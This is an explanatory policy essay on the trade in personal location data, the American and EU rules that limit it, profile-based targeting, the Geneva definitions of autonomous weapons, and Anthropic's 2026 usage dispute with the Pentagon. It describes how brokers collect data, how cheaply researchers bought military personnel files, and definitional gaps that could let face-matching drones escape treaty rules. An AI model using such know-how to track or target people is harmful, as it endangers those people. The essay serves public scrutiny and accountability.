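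In Xinjiang, people who left detention often remained on the list. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved freely for a week after his release, until he set off an alarm at the entrance to a shopping centre. The police told him to avoid public places. When he asked whether he should just stay at home, an officer agreed that it would be better.

Deportation is harder to reverse than detention, because the person leaves the court's reach. Law360's *1st Circ. Backs Notice Requirement For 3rd-Country Removals* reports that in September 2026 an appeals court largely kept in place an order requiring the government to give people notice and a real chance to object before deporting them to a country other than their own, if they may face persecution or torture there. Law360's *DC Circ. Judges Clash Over Fate Of Deported Venezuelans* reports that judges in Washington were still arguing that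 month over an order to help bring back Venezuelans whom the government had deported after a court told it not to.

The agency has only a weak incentive to prevent mistakes because each one has few consequences for it. A wrongful stop takes up an officer's time, and most people who go home afterwards never complain, whereas a missile is expensive and a strike that kills a family may draw an inquiry. The Xinjiang platform could flag 24,412 people in a week because nobody had to justify any of the names to a court.

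Detention makes mistakes easier to count, since the agency can learn who was in the building and whether it had grounds to hold them. If ICE recorded how many people its agents questioned at each address ELITE suggested, and how many of them it had lawful grounds to arrest, it would know within weeks how often the tool sends officers to the wrong people. ICE has not published such a figure.

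## Can the trade in personal data be closed to those who would target people?

Several of the systems described so far relied partly on purchased records. ICE's address tool uses information from data brokers, and the Catholic group in Colorado that passed findings about priests to their bishops had bought app data. Supporters of the source-control view want to cut off that supply. Their case depends on whether laws or engineering can keep such records from people who would use them to choose targets.

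### From an app to a buyer

Many phone apps ask for the user's location, and some do not need it. *Surveillance for Sale*, Resch's legal analysis of the American market, describes two main routes by which the coordinates leave the phone. In the first, brokers pay developers to add a small piece of code that sends the broker the phone's location whenever the app has access to it. The second is the advertising auction, in which software offers an app's advertising space to many bidders within milliseconds. The offer can include the phone's coordinates and its advertising identifier, a string of characters that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps. Companies that lose the auction can keep the data.

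The records then pass through several companies. Gravy Analytics, an American firm, gathered location data from other suppliers, and its subsidiary Venntel sold products based on the data to government customers. In marketing material that the American Civil Liberties Union obtained through a lawsuit, Venntel claimed that its data covered more than 250 million devices and 15 billion location points a day, or about 60 per device. Few companies in the chain disclose their suppliers, so Mara would have no practical way of learning that her map app was a supplier.

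People can be identified from such data, even though sellers often call it anonymous because an identifier is not a name. ODNI (2022), a report that outside advisers wrote for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, cites a New York Times investigation that used 50 billion location points from more than 12 million phones. The journalists identified people in the data within minutes and followed President Trump's movements through the phone of someone in his Secret Service detail.

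Brokers also sell conclusions about people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection regulator, alleged that the company InMarket used people's movements to sort them into audiences such as "Christian church goers" and "wealthy and not healthy". It also alleged that Gravy Analytics listed phones that had been taken to particular churches and health-related events. Buyers may be unable to check these conclusions, and a list of supposed churchgoers could include someone who went to a church to repair the boiler.

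### What a thousand dollars bought

Sherman, Barton and colleagues (2023), in *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel*, tested how easily a stranger could buy such records. The Duke University team, with funding from the US Military Academy, searched the websites of 533 brokers for words such as "military" and contacted 12 brokers about buying data. Some requests came from an American web domain, and others came from a .asia domain with an internet address in Singapore.

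Three brokers sold them files for 12 to 32 cents a person. One file cost about $1,055 and covered 4,951 active-duty personnel in and around Washington. It listed their names, home addresses, religion, political affiliation, net worth, credit rating and whether children lived in the home. The same broker sold the .asia buyer a similar file that included ethnicity and the ages of people's children.

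The checks on buyers varied. Two brokers refused to sell because the team had no website and was not a "verified" company, and a seller of location data said it would not provide records from around military sites. Another broker said it would have to verify the team's identity unless they paid by bank transfer, and when they did, it sent the data without further questions. Two others asked the team to sign confidentiality agreements, which protect the broker more than the people in the data.

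The study is a limited test of what a hostile state could do. The payments came through Duke and were labelled that way, so a seller who looked could see that the buyer was an American university. The researchers bought no location data, and the purchases predate the American restrictions of 2024 and 2025. But the study did show that a buyer could pay less than the price of a postage stamp for a soldier's religion and politics, linked to a home address.

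### What governments buy

American intelligence agencies also buy a great deal of commercial data, ODNI's advisers found. The advisers recommended that the agencies catalogue it, because earlier attempts to do so from procurement records had failed. Baumohl (2023), in *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*, infers from this that the agencies did not know how much data they were buying or what they did with it.

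Some agencies had safeguards. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it received phone location data from around the world and put the data from phones in the United States in a separate database. Staff needed approval from lawyers, oversight officials and senior leaders to search that database, and had received it five times in two and a half years. This procedure covered only phones in the United States, so it would not have protected Mara's.

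ODNI published its first public report on these purchases in September 2026, with figures on how much sensitive data the agencies buy. Sherman (2026) argues in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* that Congress should require the same reporting from federal law enforcement agencies.

According to Resch, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported in 2023 that three of the department's agencies had broken its privacy policies when they bought phone location data. Logs showed more than 55,000 searches by the border agency, and one of its employees had used the data to track coworkers. The border agency and ICE later said they had stopped using such data, but in late 2025 ICE signed a new contract that gave it access again. Seventy Democratic lawmakers have requested a new inquiry, according to Senator Adam Schiff's office (*Schiff, Padilla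 Join Wyden, Espaillat, Colleagues to Call for Investigation of ICE*, 2026).

The FBI's position is less clear than many headlines suggested. In 2023 its director, Christopher Wray, said that the bureau had once used commercial location data in a pilot project and had no plans to do so again. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, Senator Ron Wyden asked Wray's successor, Kash Patel, whether that was still the case and whether he would promise not to buy Americans' location data. Gizmodo's *Kash Patel Admits the FBI Is Buying Private Data on Americans* quotes Patel as replying that the FBI buys "commercially available information" in line with the Constitution, and that this information had produced valuable intelligence. Uren (2026), in *FBI Says Why Get a Warrant When You Have Kash*, takes this as confirmation that the bureau buys data that can track people. That reading is reasonable because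 Patel did not make the promise, but he never said which kinds of data the FBI buys, how much, or for what purpose.

### The reports from Central Command

On 14 April 2026, during the war with Iran, US Central Command told Senator Ron Wyden's office, in answer to written questions, that it had "received multiple threat reports" of adversaries using commercial location data "to target or surveil" American personnel in the Middle East. *Foreign Adversaries Are Using Commercial Location Data to Target U.S. Servicemembers* (2026), from Wyden's office, presents the answer as confirmation that this was happening.

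Central Command had confirmed only that it had received reports. Reuters' *Exclusive-Pentagon says US military personnel are reportedly being targeted using location data* (2026) notes that the message gave no further specifics. It named no country, attack, victim or seller, and "target or surveil" could describe anything from watching a base to aiming a missile at it. Sherman thinks the adversary was probably Iran, because Iran was fighting the war, or else China or Russia. The adversary could have stolen the "commercial" data from a buyer rather than paid for it.

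Commercial location data was one of several possible sources of targeting information. The Straits Times' *US military turns off ad trackers on devices* (2026) mentions concerns that videos posted by American personnel were helping Iran to target bases. Sherman describes a Chinese company, MizarVision, that used AI to catalogue activity at American bases from Western and Chinese data. If a missile hit a base, investigators could find it very hard to establish which of these sources had guided it.

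The reports are still plausible. In 2016, a contractor reportedly showed special operations officials that it could track phones from American bases in the Middle East. An attacker interested in a base also does not need to know whose phones are there, because a cluster of phones in an isolated building is informative enough.

### Eleven websites in Minnesota

An attacker who already has a target's name may want only an address. In June 2025 a gunman disguised as a police officer went to the homes of Minnesota legislators at night, killing Representative Melissa Hortman and her husband and wounding Senator John Hoffman and his wife. According to an FBI affidavit, investigators found notebooks in the suspect's vehicle with the names of more than 45 officials and a list of 11 people-search sites. Such sites gather addresses, phone numbers and relatives' names, and offer them free or for a small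 fee.

The affidavit does not establish that the suspect found either couple through those sites. The New York Times reported that Hortman's address was on her campaign website and Hoffman's was on his legislative page. Closing the sites might therefore have changed nothing in this case. The sites matter more for people who have never stood for office and whose addresses are harder to find, such as a nurse, a witness or Mara.

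These victims' politics were public, so no one had to infer them. The sites offered anyone help with the later step of connecting a name to a place. Rules that keep data from foreign governments do not apply to an attacker in the same country.

### Whom the American rules bind

The United States has no general privacy law covering brokers. It has several narrower barriers.

| Barrier | Who must comply | What it leaves out |
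|---|---|---|
| FTC orders against location-data companies, from 2024 | The companies named | Other brokers; in Gravy Analytics' case, some national security and law enforcement uses |
| Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, 2024 | Brokers that sell sensitive data about people living in the United States | Companies selling data they collected themselves; buyers that China, Iran, North Korea or Russia does not control |
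| Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025 | Americans and American companies dealing with buyers linked to those four countries, Cuba or Venezuela | Foreign sellers; small sales of most people's data; official US government business |
| California's Delete Act | Brokers that hold data about Californians | Public records; data that companies collect from their own customers |

The FTC relies on a general power against unfair practices, so it has to investigate companies one at a time, usually after the data have been on sale for years. Its orders can be strict, and InMarket may no longer sell any location data, but competitors that the FTC has not investigated can go on selling it. The Federal Communications Commission regulates phone companies, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in favour of its attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations,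 according to Techdirt's *location data* page. That power covers phone companies but not weather apps.

The 2024 law treats membership of the armed forces as sensitive information, so it covers the files that Duke bought. It would not necessarily have stopped the sale to the .asia buyer, because Singapore is not on its list of countries. The law does forbid sales to a company in Singapore that a listed country controls, but a broker that doesn't ask who owns its customer will not know that the sale is forbidden.

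The Justice Department's rule is more demanding. It applies to most people's data only above certain quantities, such as precise locations for more than 1,000 American devices within a year. It has no minimum for data that the seller markets as being about government or military staff, or for locations around listed government sites. Removing names from the data does not exempt it. Americans who sell such data to other foreign buyers must also get the buyers to agree not to pass it on to a listed country.

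This rule had been in force for nearly a year when the war with Iran began. If the reports to Central Command were accurate, either someone broke the rule, the data came from a seller it did not cover, or the adversary got the data some other way. The public evidence does not show which. Repeating Duke's purchases would at least show whether American brokers now check their customers.

Since January 2026, California residents have been able to send a single deletion request to every registered data broker. Brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026, must check for new ones at least every 45 days, and face a fine of $200 a day for each request they ignore. Deletion would leave less data for a stalker or a foreign agency to buy. But people have to know about the system and use it, deletion does not reach copies that a broker has already sold, and brokers can keep selling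 home addresses that appear in public records.

Both federal rules on foreign sales cover data about Americans, so neither protects Mara. An American broker could sell her records to her own country's army without breaking either rule.

### Buying without a warrant

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's location records. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), it held that police also carried out a search when they obtained location data from Google about phones near a crime scene. The Court refused to exempt location data covering short periods, and it did not accept that people give up their privacy by turning on an ordinary phone service.

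In both cases the government had compelled a company to produce the data. Neither decision says whether buying similar data is also a search, and Resch found no court that had directly ruled on the question. Agencies say they need no warrant to buy data. A 1986 law forbids phone and internet companies from selling certain customer records to the government, but it does not cover brokers. The Brennan Center's *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole* points out that a phone company can therefore sell the records to a broker, which can sell them to the government.

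Judges rarely get the chance to rule on how the government uses personal data. The published terms of one location tool prohibit agencies from using its data as the basis for a warrant or citing it in court. An agent can use the tool to find a suspect and then build the case from witnesses and surveillance, so the defence may never learn of the search. Ahmad Zaidan had a similar problem when he sued over the kill list, because only the government knew what it had done with his data.

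The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would bar law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying location data and certain other records about Americans, but would let them obtain the records with a warrant or other legal order. The House passed it in April 2024, but the Senate did not. Supporters tried again in 2026, when Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a major surveillance law, was due to expire. Congress passed short extensions without the reform, then let Section 702 lapse in June. Agencies may continue collection that a court approved before then.

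Even if it passed, the Act would bind only American agencies. Private buyers and foreign governments could go on buying.

### Europe's wider rule and its exception

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of data according to what it reveals rather than who buys it. It forbids companies to process data revealing someone's ethnicity, politics, religion or sexuality unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes data from which someone could infer such a trait. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required officials to name their spouse or partner in a published declaration, which could reveal their sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a list of phones regularly detected at a mosque is covered even if it doesn't mention religion.

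The GDPR also covers companies established in the EU, wherever the people in their files live. If an EU broker held Mara's records, it would owe her the same duties it owes a resident of Berlin.

The weak point is enforcement. *The European Front in Commercial Data Exploitation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes how a Lithuanian company sold location data covering American forces in Europe to an American broker, which offered it for resale. Journalists could see hundreds of thousands of signals from phones at military sites in Germany, and four phones that went from Ramstein air base to a brothel. In 2026 Germany's domestic intelligence agency warned defence companies that foreign services could use such data to work out where their staff lived and how they commuted.

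The GDPR has the same national security exception as the EU's rules on AI and policing, so an intelligence agency's own use of bought data depends on national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. The exception is less likely to cover the seller. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that EU law still applied to phone companies that a state had ordered to pass data to its security services, and a similar argument should apply to a broker that sells data to those services. interface's *Governance of data purchases by European intelligence agencies* recommends that oversight bodies regularly check why agencies use such data, examine their logs, and publish as much as the law allows.

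The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. A leaked draft would have limited the special protection for sensitive data to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait, which would have excluded most of the inferences in a behavioural profile. The Commission dropped that change from the published proposal but kept another, under which information would not count as personal data for a company that could not itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. A broker might then argue that the GDPR did not cover its file of advertising identifiers, although the agency buying the file could easily put names to them. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject this change.

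### What a phone can withhold

Switching off the advertising identifier removes the label that lets brokers combine data points from different apps into one trail. The US National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency had recommended this for years. Wyden and Harrigan's (2026) letter to the Pentagon's inspector general attaches replies from the armed services confirming that they now do it. The Air Force began turning the identifiers off on its Windows and Android devices on 23 July 2026 and finished four days later; the other replies give no dates. The Army told Reuters that the identifiers had been disabled by default on its phones since at least February.

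Location data from military sites has nevertheless remained on sale. Wyden and Harrigan, a Republican member of the House, suggest three possible reasons: some services may have acted late or incompletely, brokers may be able to recognise phones by other details, or the data may come from personal phones that troops and contractors bring to work. They asked the inspector general to look for phones at the government's own bases in the location data it has already bought, which could help show which explanation is right. Zach Edwards, co-founder of an advertising privacy company, told Reuters that the change should keep these phones out of bulk sales, but that more complicated ways of tracking them remained.

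An app can also process data on the phone and send nothing to a central server, which leaves no central list for anyone to buy or demand. Google used to keep users' location histories on its own servers, so police could ask it for every phone near a crime scene. It has since moved the histories to users' phones, and Justice Alito, dissenting in *Chatrie*, called the procedure in the case obsolete. But other apps on the same phone may still transmit its location, and the phone network has to know roughly where a phone is to connect a call. A soldier who takes Mara's phone at a checkpoint may also find her whole history on it.

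Deleting data quickly limits how far back a new buyer can look. If a broker deletes everything after 30 days, an army that becomes interested in Mara in December cannot buy records of her journeys from March. But an army that has bought the file every month since January already has them. Retention limits therefore work best in the app itself, before anyone has sold a copy.

### The case for an open market

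Defenders of government purchases argue that the data are useful and that agencies would be foolish to ignore what anyone else can buy. Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at the March hearing that he hoped the FBI was buying the data if they helped it find a child molester or a cartel leader. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, said in an interview quoted by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that some commercial information was so sensitive that the CIA would have kept it in a safe if the agency had collected it by traditional means.

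ODNI's advisers agreed that the data were valuable. They reported that purchases can replace costlier and riskier secret collection, and that agencies believed they would be at a significant disadvantage to rivals without some access. Homeland Security analysts used a database of academic papers to find foreign researchers in the United States with previously unknown ties to their countries' militaries. Bought records also help analysts tell people apart, which reduces the risk of acting against the wrong person, so having less data may not always make targeting safer.

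The Brennan Center replies that private buyers cannot arrest, deport or imprison anyone, and that opponents of the ban have offered no evidence that requiring warrants harmed public safety. The examples that ODNI's advisers published also do little to justify buying records of people's movements in bulk. Most involve academic papers, company ownership or internet addresses, which are not the main records that the proposed ban concerns. The strongest examples may be secret, but lawmakers who cannot discuss them in public are asking voters to trust that the examples are valuable.

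The other objection is that a rival can steal data it cannot buy. The advisers themselves note that a foreign service could use a front company, or hack a broker and take everything. In January 2025 hackers said they had hacked the broker Gravy Analytics and taken its data, and they published a sample of its location records. A ban on sales would not prevent this kind of theft.

Theft requires skill that a small militia or a lone gunman may not have, so closing the trade would still exclude many buyers. But against a capable state, how much data brokers hold matters more than whom they sell to. The same is true of Mara's own government, which can order companies in its territory to hand over what they have. A map app that never sent her journeys to a server would protect her from an order, a purchase or a theft, but her phone company would still have a record of her calls to her aunt.

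## Would rules on autonomous weapons cover selection by profile?

Many governments and campaigners also want to restrict the weapon itself, the last stage of the process. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and other arms through separate protocols. Whether new rules would protect Mara depends on how they define an autonomous weapon, and above all on who counts as having chosen the target.

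### The pattern that triggers a weapon

Article 36, the British weapons policy group, sorts weapons by what a person decides before using them. Someone who fires a rifle or drops a bomb decides where and when force will land, while someone who lays a mine or switches on a missile-defence gun decides only what kind of thing it should hit. The sensor's readings then determine where and when it does so. The designer therefore has to describe the intended kind of target in terms the sensor can measure, and this description is called a target profile.

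An anti-personnel mine may explode under anything that presses on it with more than 10 kilograms, so its profile includes children and goats as well as soldiers. The group's example for an anti-vehicle mine is 150 kilograms, which both tractors and tanks exceed. A profile only approximates the targets its designer intended, and the mismatch matters more often the longer a weapon stays active and the more things pass it.

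Article 36 wants to regulate profiles because "autonomy" is hard to define, whereas every weapon of this kind must have a profile, and officials can ask what would fit it. Governments have already argued over profiles without using the word, for instance when they discussed anti-vehicle mines with fuzes so sensitive that a person might set them off. Rules about profiles would also not affect civilian AI research.

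Article 36 suggests banning profiles that represent people in any form, and profiles that a weapon can alter while in use. Commanders using weapons that are still allowed would have to know what else fits the profile, such as civilian vehicles whose engines give off the same heat as armoured ones. If states rejected the ban on profiles of people, a weaker rule could at least forbid profiles that sort people by age, race or gender, even by accident. The group points out that the law on wars between states doesn't explicitly forbid using these characteristics to identify combatants.

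### What the ICRC would forbid

In August 2026 the ICRC asked states to ban autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" and to restrict the rest to military objectives by nature. A tank or a military radar is a military objective by nature. A house, a bridge or a truck becomes one only through its use or location, and a sensor can rarely establish that this has happened. The restriction would therefore rule out a weapon that attacks utility trucks in case soldiers have taken them over.

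Without the word "used", an army could get around the proposal by buying a drone built to hunt tanks and loading it with photographs of people. Even with it, the proposal would not cover a pilot who bombs Mara's house because her name is on a list.

### Why software that makes a list is not a weapon

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) uses NATO's procedures to show that choosing a target takes many steps. Staff find a possible target, build a file, check the quality of the intelligence, decide whether an attack would be lawful, rank the target against others and seek a commander's approval. Just before the attack, the attacking forces confirm that they have found the right person or object. Armies already use software at every stage, though no system performs the whole process. An autonomous weapon can take over only the last few steps, because it cannot carry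 a headquarters' computers and intelligence.

A program like Lavender can therefore do much of the target selection without being a weapon, because at least one human decision comes between its recommendations and any strike. The definition sets no minimum for how careful that decision must be, so even a 20-second approval keeps the program outside rules on autonomous weapons. Article 36's broad category does not cover it either, because an officer who orders a bomb dropped on a listed man's home has decided where and when to strike.

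The expert group drafting the Geneva text has struggled with a similar problem within the weapon itself. Its June 2026 draft covers a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by its operator, so a weapon must do all three to qualify. Some delegations fear that a state could escape the definition by having someone rubber-stamp one of the three. Sari considers the concern valid and would define selection broadly enough to include identification, then ask which tasks people did and which they left to the machine. That would help with a drone that waits for a token click of approval, but not with a target list that a separate program has drawn up.

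The answer would change if a scoring program sent names straight to armed drones with no person in between. The June draft covers weapons together with their "functionally integrated technological components", which Sari takes to mean that different components may perform the autonomous functions. The scoring program would arguably be one of those components.

### A drone with faces and a drone with a pattern

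Suppose an officer in Mara's country approves 200 names from the scoring program. Technicians load photographs of those people into a drone, which flies over the provincial capital and attacks anyone whose face matches. Another unit uses no list of names and sets its drone to attack men carrying rifles in the border district.

| Rule | Drone with 200 faces | Drone that looks for men with rifles |
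|---|---|---|
| Article 36's preferred rule | Ban | Ban |
| ICRC's proposal | Ban, though a state could dispute that the drone is autonomous | Ban |
| Geneva text, 2026 | Probably outside the definition | Inside the definition, with no specific ban on targeting people |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous, and permitted if officials approve it |

Under the June draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous if people have defined only a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". In September, shortly before the group adopted its report, the chair explained for the record how states should read the final wording. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the reference to a group means one that the personnel "have themselves determined", such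 as a particular formation they have identified, and not a category within which the system picks its own targets. The drone that looks for rifles is therefore covered, while a list of 200 named people looks like a group that an officer has determined.

A lawyer could argue that an officer who approves 200 names in an afternoon has not really determined them. The chair also said that the definition depends on what a system can do, and a drone that can match faces might be able to find wider categories of people too. But the draft wording sets no standard for how much thought the officer must give each name, so a government that wanted its drone outside the definition would have the easier argument.

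An earlier text would probably have covered both drones. In September 2025 the group discussed wording that defined identifying a target as scanning an area and matching "a person or object" to a profile. A weapon that did this would still count as autonomous if a human had set its targets. Sari traces this wording to an ICRC proposal. The December draft left out this definition, and the sentence excluding specific targets appeared in March 2026. Some states had worried that a broad definition would cover homing missiles that their forces already use lawfully.

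Sari defends the exclusion by arguing that a weapon sent to hit one preselected target at a known location does not select anything. But the drone with 200 faces has no location for Mara and must determine which of thousands of people might be her. If the exclusion applied only to targets that someone had already located, it would still exempt the homing missiles but not this drone.

The search also creates errors that were not in the list. Suppose the face-matching software wrongly matches one in every 10,000 pairs of different faces, and 20,000 people pass below the camera in a day. Comparing each of them with 200 photographs takes four million comparisons and produces about 400 false matches, twice the number of people on the list. Better software would make fewer mistakes, but the number would still grow as more people were listed or scanned.

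Existing law applies to both drones whatever the definition. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. Sari divides this duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and confirming that the person or object about to be hit is the right one. Approving a list does not complete the duty. Norway's military manual, for example, requires forces to identify a person again if they lose sight of them. Attackers must also weigh the expected harm to civilians, which they cannot do without knowing where the target is and who is nearby. The officer who approved Mara's name in the morning could not know whether the drone would find her on an empty road or serving customers in her pharmacy.

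Sari and the ICRC disagree about who may carry out this verification. The ICRC holds that only people may make the legal judgements, so before switching on an autonomous weapon they must make them for every strike it might carry out. Sari replies that nobody can classify a specific target that the weapon has not yet found, so either every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim, or the machine must perform part of the duty.

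This argument is persuasive for the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles an area, compares radar signals with a library of hostile ones and dives at a match. The signal defines the category of target. Carrying a rifle does not make a man a fighter, and a camera cannot detect any equivalent of the radar's signal in a person. A machine that looks for armed men would have to judge membership or participation, a judgement that lawyers dispute.

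The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction as the Geneva text. Sari's 2026 paper cites the version dated 25 January 2023, which classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The drone with 200 faces fits that description. The 2023 version requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but generally exempts semi-autonomous ones. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

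### What governments agreed in 2026

The expert group's chair later told a United Nations (2026) preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report was not a treaty, and delegates avoided making it read like one. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said when presenting a revised draft that he had removed a paragraph because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties they already had.

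Several states hoped to move on to a treaty at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that Peru's ambassador, who was due to chair the relevant committee, had suggested completing a "draft protocol" by 2028. A group of seven countries had wanted it finished a year earlier. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution that Løvold treats as evidence of broad support for controls.

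The conference ended on 21 November without a treaty mandate. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the expert group received a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The CCW works by consensus among its 128 members, so a few opponents can block a treaty.

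The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections, said that existing law governs autonomous weapons, and referred to its earlier argument that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia is right that existing law applies, but lawyers disagree about what it requires of someone who switches on such a weapon, as the dispute between Sari and the ICRC shows.

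Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots ran the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though JURIST describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

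Supporters could negotiate in another forum that doesn't require consensus, as governments did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States and Russia never joined that treaty and would probably stay out of this one too. Wherever the talks take place, the negotiators are likely to start from the September text. If they keep its exclusion for specific groups of targets, even a binding treaty might not cover the drone with 200 faces.

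### Reviewing new weapons

The group Article 36 is named after a provision of Additional Protocol I that requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. States carry out their own reviews and rarely publish them. The United States, which is not a party to the protocol, reviews weapons under its own rules.

Whether a weapons review covers software depends on what the software does. Most states define a weapon by its capacity to kill, injure or damage. Sari explains that a weapon system also includes the parts directly necessary for the weapon to work. Reviewers should therefore examine a drone's face-matching program, but Lavender falls outside this definition because a bomb works without it. A state could still review a scoring program as a "means or method of warfare", and some lawyers think it should when the program shapes decisions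 about whom to attack. The treaty wording leaves room for states to disagree.

Data are harder to review than software because they change constantly. Reviewers could approve the face-matching program once, and an officer could then load a new list every morning. Each new list would change whom the weapon kills without changing how it works. A thorough review would need to cover the process that produces the lists, including its error rates and the labels used to train it.

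Article 36 reviews are also limited because they test a weapon only against existing rules. If no rule clearly forbids profiles that represent people, a reviewer has no explicit ban to apply. States also have different duties. Turkey, where the Kargu-2 drone was made, is not a party to the protocol, and in September its delegate told the United Nations meeting that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

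### Limits inside the weapon

Engineers can build some restrictions into a weapon, whatever a treaty requires. A drone that recognises only radar signals cannot look for Mara. But these restrictions are often just settings. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises types of target, normally attacks an object that the pilot has assigned to it. Sari reports that, according to the manufacturer, each user sets its own policy on whether the bomb may attack something else when it cannot find that object. An operator can therefore change the range of targets the weapon may select without buying a new one.

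An army could also leave face and phone recognition out of its weapons. Inspectors could check this more easily than an officer's state of mind, although a later software update could add the feature. Armies might object that recognition protects people, because a missile that can check a face could turn away from the wrong person. Recognition that can only cancel a strike is much safer than recognition that can start one. But the group Article 36 warns that commanders who trust a weapon to avoid protected people may use it where they would otherwise have held back. The group would not let commanders count on such a feature when they estimate civilian harm.

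Limits on area and duration reduce both the number of mistakes and how much a commander must know in advance. If the drone with 200 faces could search only one street for an hour, and 500 people passed, the same software would make about 10 false matches instead of 400. Such limits matter more as weapons stay in the air longer. The Harpy, for example, can search for two and a half hours. A cap on the number of attacks would also help, because an unreliable process makes more errors the more often it is repeated. None of these limits would correct a list that was wrong before the drone took off. The Geneva group's 2023 report listed limits on targets, duration and the scope of operations among possible measures, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

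Logs could help investigators find such mistakes afterwards. A useful log would record which list or profile the weapon carried, who approved each name and when, what the sensor detected and how closely it matched. The weapon may destroy itself in the attack, so it would have to transmit the log beforehand, which jamming can prevent. Each entry can include a short code computed from the entry before it, so that if someone changes an entry, the codes that follow no longer match. The army could give the latest code, which reveals no secrets, to a court or a parliamentary committee every day, so that outsiders could later check that nobody had rewritten the log.

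An army could still refuse to disclose the log, and a complete record of approvals would not show whether the officer had a good reason to approve a name. But a rule on logs could apply to both the scoring program and the drone, and states could adopt it without agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is.

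## Can AI companies keep their models out of profile-based targeting?

A treaty on autonomous weapons may never cover software that draws up target lists, but the company that supplies the software can set conditions on its use. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried to keep two such conditions in its dealings with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The dispute led to two court rulings and a contract for a rival, and made public an unusual amount of evidence about how much power a supplier has over a military customer.

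### What Anthropic refused

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms on which American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic let military users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with it, but had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services.

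Anthropic had different reasons for refusing to support fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence. That objection could lapse as models improve. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, an objection that does not depend on how reliable the models are.

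The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* summarises reports by the New York Times and The Atlantic that Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on the use of purchased data. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, wanted permission to collect and process unclassified commercial data on Americans, including location records and browsing histories. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material gathered under the main foreign surveillance law. In return, it wanted a binding promise that commercial data on Americans would be off limits, and the Pentagon refused.

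The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, gave a different account. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as saying that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. Both accounts could be true if the two sides disagreed about whether analysing purchased records counts as surveillance.

Neither restriction would have protected Mara. She is not American, and Amodei's statement supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. A program that only lists people abroad for an officer to approve is neither of the two uses that Anthropic refused.

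### The designation and the courts

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then told his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the United States had never applied to an American firm, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Three days earlier, he had threatened instead to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

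Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin added that the Pentagon could still buy its AI elsewhere.

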